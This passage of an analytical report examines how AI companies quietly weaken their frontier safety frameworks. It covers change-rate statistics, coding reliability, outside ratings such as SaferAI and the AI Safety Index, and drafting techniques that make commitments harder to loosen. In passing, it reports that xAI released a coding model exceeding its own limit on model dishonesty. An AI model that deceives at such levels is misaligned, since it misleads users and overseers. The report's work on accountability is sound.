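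In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had promised a fuller record, saying it would "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log" (quoted in the online commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). Taken literally, that covers all 86 changes.

### What the 75% figure measures

Across the twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75% (interval 70% to 80%). Most of the changes were weakenings in nine of the twelve revisions. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out, and falls to 70% without the 54 commitments that were weakened in some ways and strengthened in others.

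The weakened commitments make up roughly 43% of all commitments in the older texts, not three-quarters, because companies left about 230 others materially unchanged.

They also added 173 new commitments, which Zhu leaves out of the 75% because there is no earlier wording to compare them with. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That would overstate the strengthening, since a new sentence beginning "we may" also counts as an addition. But the 75% figure alone would be misleading for a revision like Meta's, in which new commitments far outnumbered weakened ones.

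### Whether companies say less about weakenings

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a change whether it weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make clear that the commitment had changed when the change weakened it.

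Much of this gap comes from Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, the company fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without those revisions, the strict figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

In Zhu's statistical test, a gap as large as the original one would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the test treats the changes as independent, even though changes in one revision share a changelog and probably the same writers. Zhu considers the test too optimistic for this reason when comparing types of changelog, and the same objection applies here.

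Comparing the revisions individually gives better evidence. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight, with Anthropic's version 2.0 as the exception. But some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. Anthropic's version 3.0 had only four strengthenings, and 77% of its weakenings were unannounced, against 75% of its strengthenings. The results suggest that companies say less about weakenings, but they are too weak to establish a general habit.

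They also do not show that anyone meant to hide a change. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan partly attributed NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger to "structural secrecy", in which specialization keeps people in any one part of an organization from seeing all of the organization's departures from the rules. A changelog could be incomplete for the same reason, because its writers would describe the changes they had planned and miss individual commitments that changed along with them. This would explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why weakenings go unannounced more often.

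The other explanation is that organizations often separate the formal structure they show to outsiders from what they do. We would expect such an organization to publicize its new commitments and say less about the ones it had loosened. Zhu thinks this fits the gap better but draws no conclusion about intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new procedures. Comparing texts cannot show whether someone forgot to mention a change or chose not to. The gap also shrinks so much without Google DeepMind that there is little evidence for preferring either explanation.

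### Lists, long announcements and redlines

Three of the eight accounts were prose announcements and five were itemized changelogs. The combined strict rate was 70% for the announcements and 61% for the changelogs. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labeling three of the eight accounts as prose. In 13% of them, the gap was at least as large as the actual one, so the difference may well be due to chance.

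The strict rate was more closely related to the number of items in an account than to its length. Zhu used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if accounts with more items always had lower strict rates and 0 if there were no relationship. It was −0.58 for the number of items and −0.24 for the number of words. Google DeepMind had the lowest strict rate, 48%, with six items in 358 words. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count but only three items, and its strict rate was 67%.

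Eight revisions are too few to establish that lists help. Microsoft also published six items, and its strict rate was 86%. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation fell to −0.13. A list probably helps only if its items are specific enough to identify individual commitments.

A test of one redline gives clearer evidence. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found five material changes: four weakenings and one addition. Anthropic had described the edits as "two minor updates". The redline showed all five changes, but someone who read only the company's two written summaries would have missed one completely and learned only the general subject of another.

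The redline marked fifteen passages, six of which contained only editorial changes, and readers had to work out which edits mattered. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not say anywhere whether the new wording made the commitment weaker or stronger.

### How reliable the coding is

The study's most serious weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of the author. A Claude model helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. The later checks also used Claude models: three new runs of the whole exercise, a blind recoding of the 249 entries where any run had disagreed, and two different models that coded a sample of 50. Anthropic, one of the companies studied, makes Claude, so people or another company's model would have been a more independent check.

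Agreement was lowest on what counts as announced. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two models that coded the sample scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's own codes on whether a change was material, but 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. Those last two scores are below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements about announcement were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. They had little effect on the total, as the strict rate for the sample was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's.

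The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate's confidence interval, 26% to 35%, does not include uncertainty about how to classify entries, so it makes the figure look more exact than it is.

Some of the coding was generous to the companies. Anthropic had promised to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately, and version 3.0 removed that promise. Zhu counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", though few readers would have learned from that phrase that the promise was gone.

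The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a changelog reports one change and omits another, the strict rate is 50%, but it rises to 75% if the coder splits the omitted change into three commitments. To test for this effect, Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate then fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. This method can undercount unannounced changes, because a section may contain several of them alongside one announced change.

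There are no comparable figures from other industries, such as banking or pharmaceuticals, so the results cannot show whether AI companies are unusually secretive about changes to their policies. However, a reader who relied on the companies' own accounts would have missed or only partly understood most of the changes.

### SaferAI's scores

The quality of a company's framework is separate from whether the company announces changes to it. Stelling and colleagues, working at the AI risk group SaferAI, assessed the quality of the frameworks at one point in time. Their 65 criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower scores for wording like "we may consider" than for "we will".

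In the latest version of the study, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this combined best score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% compared with 20%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying commitments their competitors have already published.

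The scores measure the frameworks against SaferAI's own demanding standard. The researchers took their criteria from a proposal that several of them had helped write. They describe it as an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. This is a conflict of interest, which the researchers disclosed.

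The researchers scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company could earn credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's 34% is also out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the version 3 texts have replaced. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, the researchers rescored them and found that changes such as xAI's switch from "would" to "may" had lowered several scores.

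### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers company conduct as well as documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these concern safety frameworks, and the rest cover subjects such as testing, current harms and openness. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

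The table compares the three measures for the companies that have a framework and appear in the index.

| Company | Strict rate, latest revision traced | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 57% | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 48% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | No account published | 16% | D |

The two sets of grades put these companies in almost the same order, but a company's grades don't predict how fully it announced its changes. Anthropic has the best grades and left more of its changes unannounced than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. The columns also cover different versions of some frameworks. Meta's SaferAI score, for example, is for the version that Meta replaced in 2026.

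The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. That phrase covers very different edits, since Anthropic removed its training pause while OpenAI's framework still contains an instruction to halt development. An overall grade may not reflect such a change. Anthropic received a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it withdrew its promise to pause in between. The Future of Life Institute recommends on its website that Anthropic reverse the withdrawal.

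The index reflects the reviewers' judgment more than a fixed set of rules. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the average grades, so outsiders cannot check how closely the reviewers agreed. The institute's summary also contains an error. It says that no company did better than C- on existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is D+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before xAI's latest revision.

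The institute openly wants to put reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

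The institute also sent the nine companies a survey, which Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI left unanswered. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, because customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, because a company with open models can still publish a framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

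### The Midas Project's Watchtower

The index comes out twice a year, so a company may revise its framework several times between editions. The Midas Project's Watchtower follows changes more closely by logging edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. This can catch changes to a document that keeps its old version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way. Most of the differences were minor, but Meta's replacement of version 1.1 included two material changes. The 64% and 30% figures cover only labeled revisions, so they exclude both of these changes.

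Watchtower also tracks possible violations, which can't be found by comparing two texts. One is xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the 50% limit.

Like the institute, the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules. Gallagher argues that a system where companies write their own rules "will converge on the weakest rules". OpenAI, Google and xAI have each disputed the project's allegations or offered a different reading of their commitments. Watchtower's entries are more useful for finding a changed sentence or a questionable release than for estimating how common these are, because the project has not defined a set of changes from which to calculate a rate.

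## How to draft commitments that resist quiet weakening

Drafting usually cannot stop a company from rewriting its own safety framework or a state from leaving an agreement. But if a sentence is precise, a company that wants to do less has to change the text rather than reinterpret it, and good rules on revision make that change easy to see. Most of the techniques for this already exist in AI companies' own policies, internet standards, climate law or trade law.

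### Keywords with fixed meanings

The engineers who write the internet's technical standards settled the meanings of their verbs in 1997. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a memo better known as RFC 2119, defined three levels:

- **MUST** (or SHALL) marks an absolute requirement.
- **SHOULD** allows exceptions for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after someone has understood the full implications and weighed them carefully.
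- **MAY** marks something truly optional.

Authors adopt the RFC 2119 meanings of words like "should" by adding a standard sentence near the start of their document. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) later clarified that only the capitalized words have these meanings, so an author can still use lowercase "should" in its ordinary sense.

A safety framework could adopt RFC 2119's definitions of MUST and SHOULD. They would prevent arguments over whether "will" is a promise or a forecast, and a change from MUST to SHOULD would be easy to spot. But RFC 2119 does not require anyone to publish their reasons for departing from a SHOULD, so outsiders cannot tell a considered exception from neglect. A framework would need an extra rule, such as "If we depart from a SHOULD, we MUST publish our reasons within 30 days."

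The main risk is overusing these words. Bradner advises using them sparingly, only where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit potentially harmful behavior, and not to impose a particular method. "Our filter MUST block 95% of the requests in test set R" is better than "We MUST use filter F", which becomes a bad rule as soon as a better filter appears. Internet standards also have a natural check that AI safety lacks. A device that ignores a MUST may fail to communicate with other devices, but a model may work perfectly well even if its developer skipped a safety test.

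### Who acts

If a framework names the person or body that decides, the company has to edit the text before it can give the decision to someone else. G42's framework lists the four officials on its AI governance board, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind's refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so the company could change which bodies decide without editing the text. Naming roles instead of people keeps the text valid when staff leave, though a reorganization will still require a revision.

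All four of G42's officials are company insiders. If the actor is supposed to be independent, the text also has to define independence. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, which it defines as being family, being romantically involved or sharing a home. The same rule covers the reviewers' superiors. These criteria are much harder to interpret loosely than "qualified" or "independent", but they shrink an already small pool of experts.

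The same policy shows how to divide a decision so that one person cannot block it. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report on a highly capable model if the public version is "significantly redacted". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it is, and the review goes ahead if one of them does, even if the other three consider the redactions minor.

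### Triggers and consequences

In the frameworks Zhu compared, revisions repeatedly removed a number from a trigger. A trigger is harder to loosen without editing its text if it states the measure, the amount and the baseline years, as in "twice the average rate of progress from 2020 to 2024 on measure M".

One of Anthropic's safety goals had most of these features. The company aimed to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its method with bounties that ran from April to September. Readers knew in advance what the comparison would be and when it was due, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

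Numbers can become obsolete, and companies can game them. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule on how much computing to use to draw out a model's abilities, because new research can make such methods outdated. xAI released a model that scored 49% on a test with a limit of 50%. A framework can reduce both problems by pairing the number with a judgment, as in "if the model scores above 50%, or if the outside tester considers it dangerous, whichever comes first". The company cannot dispute the number, and the tester can catch a model that scores just below it. The framework can also set a date for reviewing the number and keep the old one in force until the company adopts a replacement.

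Precision also turns trivial lapses into breaches. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. A grace period, such as "every three months, or up to 14 days later if we publish the reason", would have excused the delay without halving the number of assessments.

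The consequence is safest when it takes effect by default. "We will consider restricting the model" has no effect until somebody decides to act. "The model MUST stay offline until the tester confirms safeguard S" applies without a further decision, and anyone who wants to release the model has to get the confirmation. However, a false alarm can keep a harmless model offline for weeks. This puts the people who run the tests under pressure to find nothing, as Karnofsky reported from Anthropic, so such a default works better when an outside body does the testing.

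### Lists and definitions

Companies can loosen a list by changing the words that introduce it. When Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without a new version number, it changed one "i.e." to "e.g.". Zhu notes that this turned a complete list of the ways an outcome could count as "net new" into a list of examples, but did not classify the edit as material.

A fully closed list of risks stops a company from quietly dropping one, but it leaves out any danger that nobody foresaw. The best compromise is usually a minimum list: "We MUST test for at least the following risks." The company can add a risk at any time but has to edit the list to remove one.

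Definitions need similar protection when they refer to another document. OpenAI's Pentagon contract depends on "Department policy", which the Department can rewrite. Specifying the policy's date would tie the contract to that version, but also exclude later improvements. The contract could instead refer to "the policy in force on 27 February 2026, or any later version to the extent that it is stricter". The two sides might disagree about which version is stricter, particularly if a new policy adds one safeguard and removes another. The phrase "to the extent that" helps by letting them compare the policies provision by provision.

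### Listing what changed

The change log omitted the change to OpenAI's clause on outside access. A redline would have shown it, and publishing one takes almost no effort. But a redline marks every edit the same way, whether it adds a comma or removes a safeguard.

Zhu therefore proposes that companies be required to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this rule, Microsoft's vague entry about its "update cadence" might have read, "Framework reviews: interval extended from six months to twelve. Weaker."

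The explanations that California and the EU already require can leave out individual changes. The strict rate of unannounced changes was 60% in the three revisions that Zhu dates before California's SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they show no sign that the duty to justify changes made the changes easier to find.

Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to give the direction of each change, because the Anthropic redline that Zhu traced did not always show it. Companies should publish both the redline and the list of changes, so that the list explains the redline and readers can check the redline for anything the list omits.

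The list should also record where a commitment has gone, because a redline of the old document would show a moved commitment only as a deletion. Companies moved eight commitments to another document or to a set of recommendations, and removed 31. On the strict measure, they did not announce six of the moves and 23 of the removals.

Companies would have to label their own changes and might call a weakening "mixed" or "neutral". If an edit makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, the list should put each effect on its own line. A misleading label would still be easier to challenge than an omission, because critics could quote it beside the old and new versions. In the EU, the AI Office could check the list against both versions.

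### Keeping old versions

These drafting methods don't work if the earlier text has disappeared. Zhu had to retrieve fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not obtain three other known versions. Anthropic's policy page links to every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate page lists former Roadmap goals with their original wording and dates. But Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions of its legal compliance framework.

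A good rule would require the company to keep every version at a permanent address and publish a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and even a one-letter edit changes it. Zhu recorded fingerprints for the files in the study, so anyone can check whether a company has since replaced a file while keeping its name. The company's lawyers may dislike such an archive because it preserves evidence of broken promises.

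### Notice and outside approval

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a revision on the day it takes effect, and California lets companies publish even later. Under either rule, a company can weaken a safeguard before anyone outside it can object.

Treaties often require states to give notice before withdrawing. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice, and the 1963 test ban treaty requires three months. An AI company could similarly promise that changes weakening its commitments will take effect 90 days after publication, while changes strengthening them will apply immediately. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so even a 30-day notice period would have kept the earlier standard in force at release.

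The delay is a problem when a rule is causing harm, for example if a required test turns out to expose dangerous information. The company should be able to suspend such a rule at once, but only under an escape clause with its own conditions, so that "urgent" does not become a routine reason for skipping the notice.

Requiring an outside body's approval makes it possible to block a change as well as delay it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust can object but cannot stop them. The company already requires the Trust's approval when it selects outside reviewers. Changing "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" would give the Trust the same power over revisions. The veto could apply only to changes that weaken the policy, so that it would not hold up improvements. It would offer little protection if the outside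 body depended on the company for its funding or the appointment of its members.

### Rules against backsliding

The Paris Agreement has a rule against backsliding. Under Article 4.3, each country's next climate plan "will represent a progression beyond" its current one. A country may also adjust its plan at any time to make it more ambitious.

The clause is a useful model but not a strict one. By Bodansky's account of treaty verbs, its "will" states an expectation, not a legal duty. Countries also measure their targets differently, so it can be hard to tell whether a new plan goes further. And a country can leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice.

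Anthropic has a similar clause for its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The details may change, but the company "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". The word "will" makes this a firm promise, and the clause lets Anthropic replace an old filter with a better one, but it does not specify how to compare them. If the new filter blocked more requests in English but fewer in other languages, Anthropic could call it more robust overall while a critic could call it weaker. The clause would be easier to enforce if it required the new filter to do at least as well as the old one in every language on a fixed test.

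A strict rule against weakening commitments may lead companies to make weak ones from the start. Some evidence fits the broader worry that companies make ambitious promises most easily when they don't expect to have to keep them soon. Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. The researchers suggest that these companies may face less pressure to follow through on what they write, though they may also have good ideas that the leaders could copy.

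The rule is therefore more realistic if it protects the overall level of safety rather than each individual procedure. It can also allow exceptions under stated conditions.

### Settling disputed readings before release

OpenAI itself resolved the ambiguity in its framework, in the safety report for the model that the disputed rule covered. Anthropic's policy gives the same power to an insider, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a company narrows a duty through interpretation, neither a redline nor a list of changes would show it.

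A framework could instead name an outside body to decide such questions, and require the company to publish the answer before it releases the model. If the body has not answered, the stricter reading should apply. Courts apply a similar rule to some contracts, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. This would reverse the incentive to be vague, because an ambiguous sentence would delay the company or restrict what it could do.

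The rule would also delay releases, because a company's staff may have to interpret dozens of sentences before a release and an outside body could not rule on all of them. The rule could be limited to readings that let the company skip a test or safeguard. The outside body would still need technical experts, access to confidential evidence, and enough money to be able to reject the company's preferred reading.

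### Escape clauses that expire

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models trade agreements between governments whose industries make unpredictable demands for protection from foreign competition. An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend its obligations if it accepts an agreed penalty. In the model, if the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, they hardly ever use the clause, and the agreement may collapse when demands for protection become intense. With the right penalty, the clause makes the agreement easier to reach and more durable.

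In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) compared countries with and without laws for imposing antidumping duties, which are tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow these duties as an exception. Countries with such laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. This is some evidence against the view that every exception weakens a commitment. It also partly answers the objection that strict wording discourages commitments, because a company might accept a stricter rule if it knew the rule allowed exceptions.

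Governments have a reason not to abuse trade exceptions, because the countries they harm may retaliate. An AI company that lowers its safeguards may instead gain customers, so drafters have to write a deterrent into the clause that allows it.

The WTO's rules on safeguards, which are temporary barriers against a surge in imports, show how to do this. The table compares them with OpenAI's competitor clause and a possible replacement.

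| | WTO safeguard | OpenAI, version 2 | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Surging imports cause or threaten serious injury to a domestic industry | A rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | A rival has released such a system to the public |
| Who decides | The government, after a public investigation | OpenAI | The board, after an outside tester confirms the condition |
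| Disclosure | A published report and notice to the WTO | A public acknowledgment and evidence that its safeguards are still better | The tester's finding and the board's reasons, before the safeguards change |
| When it lapses | After four years, or eight with an extension | No date | After 90 days, or when the rival adds safeguards; renewal needs a new finding |

The replacement covers only public releases because an outside tester usually could not examine a rival's internal model. Waiting for the tester would slow the company down, which is part of what keeps it from using the clause habitually.

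Drafters also have to check whether other provisions offer an easier way around a commitment. When the United States imposed safeguard tariffs on steel in 2002, the WTO ruled against them and the government withdrew them the next year. In 2018 it imposed steel tariffs again, but relied on an exception for measures that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security. When the WTO later ruled against these tariffs too, the government rejected the rulings. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem, because its safety committee can take rivals' models into account without invoking the competitor clause. The clause's conditions would matter more if OpenAI added, "We MUST NOT lower a safeguard because of another developer's conduct except under this clause."

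Companies sometimes do more than their written commitments require. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its policy probably did not require the pause, so it probably would not stop Anthropic from ending the pause early.

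### Redrafting one sentence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets employees report violations. If the company decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. The sentence then ends:

"we may provide public notice of the same."

Because of the word "may", Anthropic could confirm a serious violation, tell its board and never tell the public. A stricter version might read:

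"If the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust finds that Anthropic has broken this policy, the Officer MUST publish a notice on the policy's web page within 30 days. The notice MUST identify the commitment, the dates, the models affected and the remedy. The Officer MAY withhold a detail only if the Trust agrees that publishing it would endanger security or expose the person who reported the violation. Anthropic MUST NOT release a new model while a notice is overdue."

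The redraft changes all six dimensions of the commitment.

| | Original | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Violations that involve "a material safety risk" | Every violation |
| Trigger | Anthropic decides that the report is substantiated and the risk is material | Any one of three named parties finds a violation |
| Actor | "we" | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Strength | "may" | MUST |
| Disclosure | "public notice", with no required contents | The commitment, dates, models and remedy |
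| Consequence | None | No new releases while a notice is overdue |

The wider scope would require notices about minor lapses, but Anthropic has shown that this is manageable. In October 2024 it published four cases where it fell short of its policy, including the evaluations that were three days late.

Suppose an employee reports that a team skipped a required safety review, and Anthropic wants to keep this quiet without breaking the new rule. It has several options:

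- **Never finish the investigation.** The 30 days start only when somebody finds a violation, so the company could leave the case open for a year.
- **Keep the report from the Trust.** The policy requires quarterly updates on such reports to the board but not to the Trust. If the Officer and the board decided that there was no violation, the Trust might never hear of it.
- **Change the policy.** Anthropic could remove the review requirement and argue that nobody is now in breach.
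- **Rename the release.** It could call its next model an update, as Google did when it said that a much stronger Deep Think ran on an existing model.

Four more sentences would close most of these gaps:

"The Officer MUST send every report to the Trust within seven days. If nobody has decided the matter within 60 days, the Officer MUST publish a notice that it is unresolved. The version of this policy in force on the day of the alleged violation applies. An update that improves a model's capabilities counts as a new model."

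The commitment has grown from eight words to well over a hundred, which makes it harder to read and gives lawyers more phrases to dispute. They could dispute "improves", for example, since almost every update improves something. Unresolved notices could also embarrass teams that turn out to have done nothing wrong. The procedure still depends on an employee who notices the missing review and is willing to report it.
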